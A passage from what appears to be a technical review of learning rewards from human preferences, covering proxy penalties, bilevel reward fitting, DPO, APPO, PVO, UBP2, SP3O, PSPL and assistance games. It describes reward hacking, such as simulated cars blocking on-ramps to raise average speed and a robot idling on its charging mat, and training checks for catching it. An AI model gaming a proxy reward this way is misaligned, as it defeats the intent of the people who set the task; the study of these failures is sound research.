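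One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speed means shorter commutes. But when an algorithm optimised average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them on the ramps stood still.

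Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is the increase in average reward per step over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visits to each state and action differ from the reference policy's. It is the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's, averaged over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

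With r = 0.9, a policy that concentrates evenly on half of the reference's visits has χ² = 1, so the theorem guarantees an improvement once the proxy gain exceeds 0.44. A policy that always stays on the charging mat has χ² = 99, and its proxy gain would have to exceed 4.3. A poorer proxy lowers the largest true gain the theorem can guarantee, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². With χ² = 1, that maximum is 0.63 for r = 0.9 and 0.27 for r = 0.5.

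To use the result, an algorithm maximises the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy. If the right-hand side of the bound is positive, the policy has improved under the true reward. The theorem requires that, in every state, the new policy takes only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes there. In some tasks no policy makes the bound positive, even though a better policy exists.

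The penalty applies to the states that the robot reaches as well as to its choices in each state. Small changes in individual choices can add up over a long run. In a simulator of diabetes care, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to guarantee an improvement. They also prefer χ² to the KL divergence because it more heavily penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. For a step that the new policy takes 100 times as often as the reference, the main term is about 100 in χ² and 4.6 in the KL divergence.

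They tested the penalties in five environments, with five training runs per setting. The table gives the median true return, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
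| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference policy. The χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control but only 11% in the pandemic task. Only the language-model test used a learned proxy, and it used a larger reward model in place of the true reward.

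The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that a builder cannot identify the best strength this way. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues gave too few updates to the discriminator, the network that estimates χ² by learning to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Some policies still reached states and actions that the reference never visited, where the theorem's bound does not apply. More training reduced these visits.

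Liu and colleagues also calculate the worst true gain that is consistent with a given correlation:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

For r = 0.9, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.8, the new bound guarantees a true gain of 0.46, where the earlier bound guarantees 0.40. In the experiments, policies trained on the new bound had better worst-case returns, as expected given that they were trained for that measure, and remained competitive on true return. But r is unknown in a real task, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose control.

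### Fitting the reward to the policy it produces

Another approach, used by Christiano and colleagues, is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), repeatedly refining the reward can reduce the shift, although the reward then keeps changing during training. But when such systems refit the reward, they treat the recorded comparisons as fixed. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue in *PARL* that this is the wrong objective, because changing the reward changes the policy and therefore the next comparisons.

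They write the task as a bilevel problem, which is an optimisation problem that contains another one:

- Upper problem: choose reward parameters ν to maximise G, the average log-probability that the learned reward gives to people's answers about pairs of runs from the policy θ*(ν).
- Lower problem: find θ*(ν), the policy parameters that maximise the return under the reward with parameters ν.

The gradient of G with respect to ν then has two parts. If U is the log-probability of one answer,

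∇G = E[∇U] + E[U × Σ ∇ log π(a|s)],

where the sum covers the steps in the runs. The first term is the usual one and improves predictions on the current pairs. The extra term accounts for the change in which pairs appear. Suppose 30% of pairs come from the wet corridor, where the average log-probability is −0.6, and the rest come from places where it is −0.2. If a small change in the reward raises the wet share to 35%, G falls by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, even if no prediction changes. The ordinary update ignores this loss.

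To calculate the extra term, the algorithm must know how the best policy responds to a change in the reward. Write V for the learned return. At the best policy, the gradient of V with respect to the policy parameters θ is zero, and it must remain zero as ν changes. Differentiating that condition gives

∇θ*(ν) = −(∂²V/∂ν∂θ) × (∂²V/∂θ²)⁻¹.

For example, if V = νθ − θ², the best θ is ν/2, so raising ν by 1 raises the best θ by 1/2. The formula gives the same result: −1 × 1/(−2) = 1/2. But for a network with a million parameters, the matrix to invert has a trillion entries.

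The formula also requires a unique best policy. If the wet and dry routes tie, a tiny change in the reward can switch the robot from one to the other, so the derivative does not exist. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore assume that the lower problem has a single optimum, that the matrix of second derivatives is safely invertible, and that a policy with a small gradient is close to optimal. They argue that softmax policies, which turn scores into action probabilities, can meet these conditions. But a softmax policy approaches a fixed choice of route only as its scores grow without limit, so in many tasks there is no finite optimum.

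Under these assumptions, the average squared size of the gradient of G over T reward updates is at most a constant divided by T, which is the O(1/T) result. Making four times as many updates halves the bound on the typical gradient size. The proof assumes exact gradients, so T does not count the runs or answers needed to estimate them. The algorithm converges only to a stationary point, where no small change in the reward improves G to first order. The theorem does not bound the loss of true return, so it gives no value of epsilon.

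A high G does not guarantee good behaviour either. Both runs in a pair come from the same policy. If that policy always produced the same run, people could only guess, and G would be log 0.5, or −0.69. A reward that led the robot to produce obviously good outcomes in some runs and obviously bad ones in others could score higher, because people's answers would be easier to predict. PARL allows an extra term for prior knowledge about the reward, which might prevent this, but the theorem does not require it to.

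Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on walking, door-opening and button-pressing tasks, with scripted teachers and five runs per method. They report that it needed up to 63% fewer samples than existing methods to solve a task. The main baselines were PEBBLE and SURF, a version of PEBBLE that also learns from unlabelled clips. They limited the amount of this extra data and acknowledge that more of it could improve SURF significantly.

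According to the paper's appendix, the algorithm used in the experiments differed from the one in the theorem. The experiments used soft actor-critic to train the policy, standard software libraries to compute the gradient through the lower problem, and first-order approximations to make the calculation manageable. Such approximations usually leave out second derivatives, which make up the formula for the extra term. The appendix gives no details of what the approximation kept. The experiments are therefore evidence that this way of updating the reward can help, but the convergence theorem does not cover the program that produced the 63%.

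### Learning the policy directly

A builder can also skip the separate reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 for language models, reverses the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Apart from a constant, that policy implies the reward

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

DPO inserts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy until the formula predicts people's answers. If the reference policy chooses the two corridors equally often, β is 1, and people prefer the dry run 88% of the time, DPO produces a policy that takes the dry corridor 88% of the time.

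Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare this with learning a reward first. They score each method by true reward minus the KL penalty. They first assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and under those assumptions the result depends on what each network can represent.

| Can the reward network represent the true reward? | Can the policy network represent the best policy? | Which approach does better |
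|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both find the best policy |
| Yes | No | Reward first does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | Direct learning does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Equal if both networks can represent the same rewards; otherwise either may win |

In the last case, a version of DPO that collects new comparisons as the policy changes can beat both approaches, because its data come from the current policy.

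Learning the reward first can work better than DPO when data are limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two successive choices, where the reward for the first depends on only k of d features. The best policy must also account for what may follow the first choice, so its parameters can depend on all d features. With n comparisons, a practical method for learning the reward has an error of order √(k log d / n), while DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For d = 1,000, k = 5 and n = 1,000, these are 0.19 and 1, ignoring constants. Because d/n shrinks faster as n grows, the two formulas are equal at about 29,000 comparisons, and beyond that they no longer prove an advantage for learning the reward first. A slower method that searches for the few relevant features has an error of order k log d / n, which keeps the advantage for any n.

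Experiments with a language model of 774 million parameters agreed with this, as reward learning's lead grew with fewer samples. The evidence is less direct for robots, because the theory treats a complete response as a single action, and a robot on a slippery floor cannot choose its complete trajectory. Taranovic and colleagues also note that direct methods struggle when preference data are scarce. A robot builder with a few hundred comparisons and a task that depends on a few features therefore has some reason to learn the reward first. Direct learning does not avoid the shift in behaviour, because its implied reward must also extrapolate when the policy produces something new.

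### Signs of trouble during training

The clearest warning is that the learned return rises while people rate the new behaviour lower. To check for this, the builder can regularly show people runs from the current policy and an earlier one, without saying which is which. If the learned reward predicts that the new policy should win 88% of these comparisons and people choose it in only 45 out of 100, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The builder should then go back to an earlier policy, collect comparisons of the new behaviour and refit the reward.

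Before these answers are added to the training set, they should be used to test how well the learned reward predicts preferences about the current policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* supports this test, as it evaluates a learned reward by its errors on pairs from the policy trained on that reward. Accuracy on old held-out answers can stay at 90% while accuracy on new behaviour falls towards 50%.

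*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends monitoring the divergence from the reference policy and inspecting examples with extreme rewards. As the divergence grows, the old comparisons provide less evidence about the new policy, although this does not prove that anything is wrong. Watching the highest-scoring runs takes little effort and can be very effective. One video of the delivery robot sitting on its mat would show a problem that is not visible in the average error of 0.01.

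A learned reward can also appear sound only because the policy trained alongside it never visited the states where the reward is wrong. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues used learned rewards to train new policies from a random start and found that this sometimes failed. Training new policies from scratch several times is therefore a useful test, especially if the builder plans to reuse the reward.

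Rare dangers need their own tests. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a self-driving model that gets better on average at predicting human driving but worse at handling rare hazards. Suppose a hazard occurs once in 100,000 predictions, and the model gives the right manoeuvre a probability of 50% instead of 99%. This adds only 0.000007 to the average loss, so an improvement of 0.001 on wide, empty roads would outweigh it.

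Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose giving each requirement its own data and its own acceptable loss, and holding some requirements back from training. Their simplest estimator compares the average squared excess over the acceptable loss on training requirements with the average on the wider population of requirements. By their formula, estimating the difference within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples. Few robot builders could write that many requirements. Builders can still test a short list of known hazards one by one, but good results on the list are weak evidence of safety against hazards that nobody thought to include.

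## Algorithms with both a proof and benchmark results

Several recent algorithms have both a theorem and results on standard benchmarks, unlike FREEHAND, which has a guarantee but which nobody can run exactly, and PEBBLE, which runs well but has no guarantee. In each case, however, the researchers tested a program that differs from the algorithm they analysed, so a builder who wants to rely on the theorem has to know what changed.

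### Pessimism as a game

FREEHAND requires a search for the least favourable reward within its confidence set, which is intractable for neural networks. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the constraint with a penalty. Their algorithm, APPO, alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to increase its lead over the recorded behaviour. The other changes the reward to reduce that lead, at the cost of a penalty for departing from the best-fitting learned reward r̂:

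penalty = λ × average over recorded pairs of |[r(A) − r(B)] − [r̂(A) − r̂(B)]|

The penalty depends only on differences between runs, because comparisons reveal nothing else.

Suppose the delivery robot's only decision is its route, λ is 10, and the policy always takes a route that appears in a share p of the recorded runs. Lowering that route's return by 1 reduces the policy's lead by 1 − p. It also raises the penalty by 10 × 2p(1 − p), because the change affects a recorded pair only if exactly one of its two runs took the route. The reward update therefore lowers the route's return whenever p is below 1/20. It would lower the return of a roof terrace route that appears in 1% of the runs, but not that of a dry corridor route that appears in half of them. The builder sets this threshold through λ, and no rule for choosing λ works on every dataset.

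The full algorithm adjusts a value function instead of the reward and uses a fitted model of the transitions to avoid running every new policy in the environment. The theorem assumes that the classes of rewards, transitions and value functions contain the true ones. Like FREEHAND's theorem, it also assumes that the recorded runs cover the complete runs of the best policy.

APPO learns from a small labelled dataset and a larger unlabelled one. The number of labels it needs to come within ε of the best policy grows as 1/ε², the same rate as FREEHAND. The number of unlabelled runs grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε multiplies that number by 16.

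### The value alignment loss

In *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, Kang and Oh (2026) trace the slower rate to APPO's repeated updates. In their analysis of a close variant, the number of update rounds grows as 1/ε², and the proof must cover every policy those rounds could produce. This multiplies the usual 1/ε² by another 1/ε². Their algorithm, PVO, avoids the rounds by fitting a single value function and acting on it.

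PVO first fits a reward r̂ to the labelled pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula or a similar one, and fits a transition model to the recorded steps. It then looks for a function f(s, a) that estimates the return still to come after action a in state s. Any candidate f implies a reward for every step:

r_f(s, a) = f(s, a) − E[V_f(s′)]

Here V_f(s′) is the value of the best action in the next state, according to f. If f puts the value of a step at 3 and the value of the position it leads to at 4, the step itself must cost 1. PVO adds up these implied rewards over each recorded run and chooses the f that minimises the value alignment loss:

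loss = sum over pairs of {[r_f(A) − r_f(B)] − [r̂(A) − r̂(B)]}²

Suppose f gives the dry corridor a value of 3 and the wet one a value of 2, and the robot acts according to f for the rest of each run. The values of the later positions cancel in the sum, so the implied returns are also 3 and 2. If the returns under the learned reward are 3 and 1, they differ by 2 while the implied returns differ by 1, so this pair adds (1 − 2)² = 1 to the loss. Lowering the wet corridor's value to 1 would reduce the pair's contribution to 0.

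Most reinforcement learning programs use a temporal-difference (TD) loss, which penalises, at each step, any gap between f(s, a) and the sum of the learned reward and the value of the next state. Kang and Oh object that comparisons of runs do not determine the rewards of single steps. For example, the learned reward might be 2 too high at one step of the dry route and 2 too low at the next. The route's total would still be correct, so comparing runs would not reveal the error. The true value function would have no value alignment loss on this route but would have a TD loss at both steps, so training with the TD loss would push the values away from the truth.

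### PVO's bound in numbers

With high probability, PVO provably finds a policy within ε of the best using on the order of C²κ²/ε² labelled pairs, multiplied by a logarithmic term for the size of the reward class. C measures coverage, and κ again measures how hard it is to infer a difference in returns from the answers. The number of unlabelled pairs also grows as 1/ε².

With a logistic link, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and returns between 0 and 5, κ is 2 + exp(5) + exp(−5), or about 150. κ² is then about 22,600, so an error of 0.5 requires 22,600/0.25, or about 90,000 labels, not counting coverage, logarithmic and constant factors in the formula. With returns that could differ by up to 10, the number would be about 1.9 billion.

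Kang and Oh's experiments used 500 or 1,000 labels. Solved for the error, the formula gives 150/√1,000, or 4.7 on a scale of 5, for 1,000 labels. For 500 labels it gives 6.7, which is larger than the scale and so guarantees nothing. The formula for unlabelled data contains the square of the run length. With values up to 5, an error of 0.5 and runs of 500 steps, it gives 25 million pairs, while some test tasks had datasets of only 600 runs.

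PVO's faster rate also depends on a stronger coverage assumption. PVO's data must cover every policy that acts greedily on some candidate f, whereas APPO's need to cover only the best policy. PVO needs the broader coverage because its analysed form does not use pessimism. If a few lucky recordings led to a high estimate for the roof terrace, the value alignment loss would not lower it, and the greedy policy would send the robot there. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the data contain enough terrace runs to correct the estimate.

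### Tests on Meta-World

Kang and Oh tested PVO on eight tasks from Meta-World, a robot-arm benchmark, with five random seeds per setting. A script generated the labels from the true returns of 25-step segments. One group of datasets came from the stored experience of agents in training. The other mixed expert runs with runs from weaker policies, random policies and experts at other tasks. They mainly compared PVO with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a standard method for fixed datasets, trained on the learned reward with a TD loss.

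| Average success rate over eight tasks | IQL | APPO | PVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored experience, 500 labels | 54% | 54% | 66% |
| Stored experience, 1,000 labels | 59% | 56% | 69% |
| Mixed expert data, 500 labels | 58% | 26% | 68% |
| Mixed expert data, 1,000 labels | 68% | 23% | 73% |

PVO had the best average in every row, but not the best result on every task. With 500 labels and stored experience, APPO pressed a button behind a wall in 64% of trials, against 39% for PVO. The results also varied a lot between seeds. With 500 labels, PVO's success rate at closing a box was 31%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across the five runs.

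The coverage assumptions predict little here, as APPO's results on the mixed data show. For several tasks, 50 of the 600 runs in that data came from an expert at the task itself, with random noise added to the actions. Data with expert runs come closer to what APPO's theorem requires than to what PVO's requires, because no realistic dataset covers every greedy policy. Yet APPO succeeded less than half as often on the mixed data as on the stored experience, while PVO did slightly better.

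The code behind PVO's results departs from the theorem in several ways. It compares 25-step segments, whereas the theorem concerns complete runs from a single behaviour policy. It also has no transition model, so it uses the value of the recorded next state where the theorem uses the expected value of the next state. APPO's code makes the same substitution.

Kang and Oh tested whether this matters by building a version of PVO with a learned transition model. Its average success rate over the four settings in the table was 68.7%, against 69.1% without the model. This is good evidence for Meta-World, but the simulated arm moves essentially deterministically, so the recorded next state is also the expected one. On a slippery floor, a step might lead half the time to a position worth 10 and half the time to one worth 0. Using the recorded position then adds an error of plus or minus 5, even when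 f is correct. Because the loss squares these errors, training would favour value functions that understate the difference between the two positions.

Another change makes the code more cautious than the analysed algorithm. The theorem's policy takes whichever action f rates highest, including actions that the data never show. The code imitates recorded actions, with more weight on those that f rates above average:

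weight = exp(β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)])

Q here corresponds to f. A separate network estimates V from the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones, whereas the theorem takes the maximum over all actions. Both changes come from IQL, and they keep the robot's behaviour close to that in the recorded data. They may be why PVO works on data that fall far short of its coverage assumption, but the proof does not include them.

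### Planning with optimism

Pessimism makes sense when nobody can collect more data, but a robot that can still explore and ask questions has reason to be optimistic and try routes that might turn out well. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) build this optimism into a planner in *UBP2*.

UBP2 trains several networks each for the reward, the transitions and the long-term value, and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. At each step, the planner imagines hundreds of action sequences, 7 or 11 steps long depending on the task. It scores each one by

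Σ γᵗ [predicted reward + λ₁ × reward uncertainty + λ₂ × transition uncertainty] + γᴴ [predicted value + λ₃ × value uncertainty],

where H is the number of steps planned. The robot takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. If the dry route has a predicted return of 3 and little uncertainty, and the terrace has a predicted return of 1 and an uncertainty of 4, a weight of 1 gives the terrace a score of 5, so the robot tries it. As the networks learn about the terrace, they start to agree and the bonus shrinks.

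The theorem bounds the regret over N episodes by a quantity of order

H³√N (Γ_d^(3/2) + Γ_r^(3/2)) + accumulated error in the value estimates.

Γ_d and Γ_r measure the most information that noisy observations could provide about the transition function and the reward function. The proof models both functions as Gaussian processes, which give a prediction and a margin of uncertainty at every point. It assumes that these margins are calibrated, meaning that with high probability, the true value at every point is within a known multiple of the margin from the prediction. It also assumes that the planner always finds the best plan.

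How fast the bound grows depends on the kernel, a formula for how similar the function's values are at nearby points. For functions that are linear in d state and action variables, the main term grows as d^1.5 × √N, ignoring logarithms. For the smooth non-linear functions of the common RBF kernel, it grows as √N × (log N)^(1.5(d+1)). With ten variables, this exceeds N until N passes 10⁷³, even without H³ and the constants. The bound is sublinear, as Nabail and colleagues state, but it is too loose to be useful for any feasible training run.

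The bound contains no term for comparisons. N counts episodes, and the proof assumes a calibrated reward model rather than deriving one from people's answers. A builder therefore cannot use the bound to calculate how many labels are needed, which PVO's theorem does allow. Nabail and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem could make the error from preference learning more explicit, and that neural ensembles may not be as well calibrated as Gaussian processes.

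The UBP2 experiments used ten Meta-World tasks with scripted answers, with 10 or 15 seeds and between 500 and 10,000 labels per task. The score is the success rate averaged over a million training steps, so it depends on learning speed as well as the quality of the final policy. UBP2 scored 76.1, and the same system without any optimism scored 62.6. The other two baselines, which do not plan, scored 60.8 and 61.6. The second is Meta-Reward-Net, which fits its reward by bilevel optimisation, as PARL does.

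Further tests removed one kind of optimism at a time, with five seeds each:

| Part removed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Reward uncertainty | 75.5 |
| Value uncertainty | 74.3 |
| Transition uncertainty | 69.8 |
| Optimistic choice of questions | 69.3 |

Performance dropped most when Nabail and colleagues changed how UBP2 selects questions, a part of the algorithm that the theorem does not cover. UBP2 scores each possible question, which is a pair of segments, by adding the average predicted probability that the first segment wins to the spread of the networks' predictions. A pair scores 0.99 if every network puts this probability at 0.99, but only 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if half put it at 0.2 and half at 0.8. The rule can therefore select a question whose answer the networks already agree on. It beat selection by disagreement on difficult tasks, but the regret bound does not explain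 why. Removing the reward bonus, which the proof does use, made almost no difference.

The planner in the theorem also controls the robot for only part of training. When the labels run out, a learned policy takes over. In a separate test, Nabail and colleagues reversed the sign of the bonuses after training, so that the planner avoided uncertain plans. Success at opening a drawer fell from 77.7 to 30.8. They suspect that the ensemble's disagreement is a useful guide for exploration but a poor measure of risk, which would make it unsuitable as the calibrated margin that the theorem assumes.

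### Policy gradients from segments

PVO and UBP2 both learn a reward before they learn a policy. SP3O, from Assmus and colleagues, skips learning a reward and adjusts the policy directly from comparisons of segments. Unlike direct preference optimisation, it allows for random transitions and for segments that start in different states.

Its preference model assumes that the judge adds two things together, the rewards inside the segment and an estimate of what the same policy would earn afterwards:

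P(A preferred to B) = logistic([R(A) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(A)] − [R(B) + γ^(L−1) Q̂(B)])

L is the segment length, R covers all the steps except the last, and Q̂ is the judge's estimate of the return from the last action onwards. This estimate may be wrong by up to ν.

Suppose every step costs 1, there is no discounting, and two segments have the same reward but end at different distances from the office. If the current policy would need 3 more steps to reach the office from one position and 7 from the other, the model predicts that 98% of answers favour the nearer one. A less skilled policy might need 10 and 12 steps, and the share would fall to 88%. Because the right answer depends on the policy's skill, old labels go out of date as the policy improves. SP3O therefore collects new ones throughout training.

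For each batch, the algorithm runs a reference policy, cuts the runs into segments, and asks many times which segment in each pair, A or B, is preferred. It infers the difference in value from the share of answers that favour A by inverting the logistic formula. It then makes the actions in A more likely in proportion to this difference, correcting for any change in the policy since the runs.

Assmus and colleagues prove that, when the current policy is the reference policy, the expected gradient from segments is the gradient of the full return multiplied by a positive constant, so a small enough step along it improves the policy. The theorem does not limit the number of comparisons or show that the final policy is close to the best one. It holds exactly only for the first update on each batch. The program makes further updates on the same data, using clipping to limit how much any one action's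 probability can count.

A second result concerns segment length. If the judge watches N steps in total and per-step rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in estimating the policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(1/(1 − γ)) × √(L × log(2/δ)/N) + γ^(L−1) × ν.

Longer segments increase the first term because they provide fewer separate samples, but they reduce the second because the judge has less of the future to estimate. With γ = 0.99 (so that values range up to 100), N = 90,000, δ = 0.05 and a judge whose estimates are off by up to 20, the bound is 20.6 for segments of 5 steps, 11.8 for 200 steps and 20.2 for 1,000 steps.

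Assmus and colleagues tested for this trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 4,000 seeds for each setting. The best segment length rose with the number of steps the judge could watch, as the formula predicts. The formula may not fully explain this result, because the correction for changes in the policy multiplies one ratio for every step and becomes less stable as segments get longer. This instability would also favour short segments when data are scarce, but the proposition does not account for it.

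The scripted judge also had an advantage over a person. It estimated the future from the rewards the robot went on to collect in the same run, while a person who sees only a 20-step clip has to guess what happens next.

In their main tests, Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O, using segment lengths of 5, 20 and 50 steps, with three other methods that learn without a reward model. They used three simulated robots and 100 seeds per setting. In the longest runs, SP3O beat all three other methods on each robot with at least one segment length. Picking the best length after seeing the results favours SP3O somewhat, and developers would have to find that length without access to the true reward.

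The number of answers required is a bigger obstacle. With 1,000-step runs and 20-step segments, the design produces 2,250 pairs per update and requires 50 answers per pair. Over 100 updates, that comes to about 11 million answers, which would take one person more than six working years at four seconds each. Assmus and colleagues accept that SP3O suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest getting it from rules or AI judges.

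### Starting from an imperfect judge

A builder may have old comparisons and a small budget for new ones, but the old answers may come from someone who partly misunderstood the task. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, describe such a judge with two numbers: β sets how consistently the judge picks the run they believe is better, and λ sets how well they know the true reward. The judge's weight for each feature differs from the true weight by a random error with standard deviation 1/λ. With λ = 2, a judge typically misjudges the penalty for a wet parcel by about 0.5, and makes the same mistake in every answer. Collecting more answers from this judge would average out inconsistent choices but would not correct that mistake.

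The PSPL algorithm uses the old comparisons to form probability distributions over the reward and the transitions. It then samples from these distributions and collects new comparisons, much as dueling posterior sampling does. Finally, it returns the best policy for the most probable reward and transitions. The theorem bounds the simple regret, which is how much lower this policy's return is than the optimal policy's.

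For a small table of S states and A actions, with runs of H steps, the simple regret after K new comparisons is at most of order √(S²AH³/K), ignoring logarithms. With 100 states, four actions and 20 steps, this bound falls to 1 on a scale of 20 after about 320 million comparisons. The full bound is also multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the number of old comparisons. With 100 old comparisons and a judge that picks the worse run at most 10% of the time, this factor reduces the bound about 9,000-fold.

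Such a large reduction is unlikely to hold in general. If every old run took the wet corridor, a million comparisons of them would reveal nothing about the dry one. Agnihotri and colleagues write that poor coverage would weaken the bound by raising the chance that the judge errs. But their formula for that chance does not measure coverage. It includes only the number of comparisons, the judge's competence, and the sizes of the features and of the gaps in return. The result can therefore hold only for datasets that already include the good choices.

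The analysed version of PSPL draws its guesses from the exact probability distributions, which have no simple formula when answers follow a logistic curve. The tested version approximates these distributions by refitting the model to randomly altered data. Each refit keeps each old comparison with probability 0.6 and each new one with probability 0.75, and adds random noise to the starting assumptions. Agnihotri and colleagues treat the result as a draw from the true distribution but give no bound on the resulting error.

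On two small control tasks, RiverSwim and MountainCar, PSPL had lower regret over five runs than dueling posterior sampling and an algorithm called LPbRL. Only dueling posterior sampling had the same data as PSPL, because LPbRL did not receive the previously collected comparisons. The judge in these runs had λ = 50, which means a typical error of only 0.02 in each weight. In other tests, regret fell as the judge became more knowledgeable or more consistent. PSPL has to know the values of both parameters, the judge's knowledge and consistency, in advance or estimate them. Agnihotri and colleagues also applied PSPL to image generation, which is far outside the small tabular problems that the theorem covers.

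### Does the proof explain the gain?

| Algorithm | What the theorem establishes | How the tested program differs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPO | Near-optimal policy; labels grow as 1/ε² and unlabelled runs as 1/ε⁴ | Recorded next states replace the transition model | 55% average success on stored experience, 24% on mixed expert data |
| PVO | Near-optimal policy; both kinds of data grow as 1/ε², with broader coverage | As APPO; the policy also imitates recorded actions | 68% and 71% on the same data |
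| UBP2 | Regret limit for calibrated Gaussian processes and perfect planning | Neural ensembles, approximate planning, and a learned policy once labels run out | Score of 76, against 63 without optimism |
| SP3O | Correct gradient direction at the reference policy | Several clipped updates per batch; the judge uses the rest of the run | Beats three rivals on the longest runs, with the best of three segment lengths |
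| PSPL | Simple regret limit for small tables | Refits to altered data replace exact sampling | Lower regret than two rivals on two small tasks |

PVO offers the best chance to connect a proof with a benchmark result, because it uses the same networks and settings as IQL but a different loss for the value function. With 1,000 labels and stored experience, replacing the TD loss with the value alignment loss raised average success from 59% to 69%. Kang and Oh made the same replacement in two other algorithms, TD3+BC and XQL, and both improved substantially. Improvement in all three algorithms is good evidence that the loss causes the gain.

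The theorem does not explain it, because the value alignment loss has no advantage over the TD loss in the idealised setting of the proof. If training with the TD loss succeeded perfectly, f would match the learned reward plus the expected next value at every recorded step. The reward implied by f would then equal the learned reward at each of those steps, so the value alignment loss would be zero. A perfect TD solution is therefore also a perfect PVO solution, and PVO's guarantee covers it as long as the class of value functions includes it.

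The advantage must come from something that the proof leaves out, such as limited networks or imperfect training. Kang and Oh suggest that the TD loss passes errors in the learned reward from step to step, while the value alignment loss spreads them over the run. This hypothesis fits the example of the two misplaced rewards. However, the new loss also trains the program on pairs of segments instead of single steps, and the ablation does not separate the effect of this change from that of the loss itself.

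The effect of extra labels also differs from what the formula suggests. The bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so going from 100 to 2,000 should reduce the bound by a factor of 4.5. On the dial-turning task, PVO did nearly as well with about 100 labels as with many more. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only an upper limit, but something other than the number of labels must have determined performance on that task.

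Training IQL and PVO on the benchmark's true reward would directly test Kang and Oh's explanation. With no reward errors to spread, PVO's lead should disappear. If it remained, something else in the training would be causing it. Researchers could also add errors to the true reward, chosen to cancel within each run, and check whether IQL's success falls further than PVO's.

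## Agents that infer a person's goal while helping

A robot that works beside someone can learn from that person's actions during the job, as well as from comparisons collected beforehand. The person can choose their actions partly to inform the robot. Researchers model this as an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

### A reward that only one player knows

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a person and a robot. At each step both see the state, both act, and both receive the same reward,

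R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where a_H and a_R are their actions and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values.

The robot's payoff is the person's actual reward, so the robot gains by learning θ, the parameters of that reward, and the person gains by revealing them. Nobody has to program learning or teaching as a separate goal. By contrast, a robot that maximises a fixed learned reward gains nothing from checking whether that reward is right.

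Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show how a person can teach a robot their goal. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a person working alone would make two staples. A robot that expected this would infer that θ was below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumes people always act as if alone will therefore misinterpret the actions of someone who is trying to teach it.

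Computing the best strategies for two players with different information is generally extremely hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the problem is exponentially easier here because only θ is private. It reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single agent plans without seeing the full state. POMDPs are still hard to solve, and the reduction assumes that someone can program both players, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality".

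### Whether the robot accepts correction

The early theory also addressed safety. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

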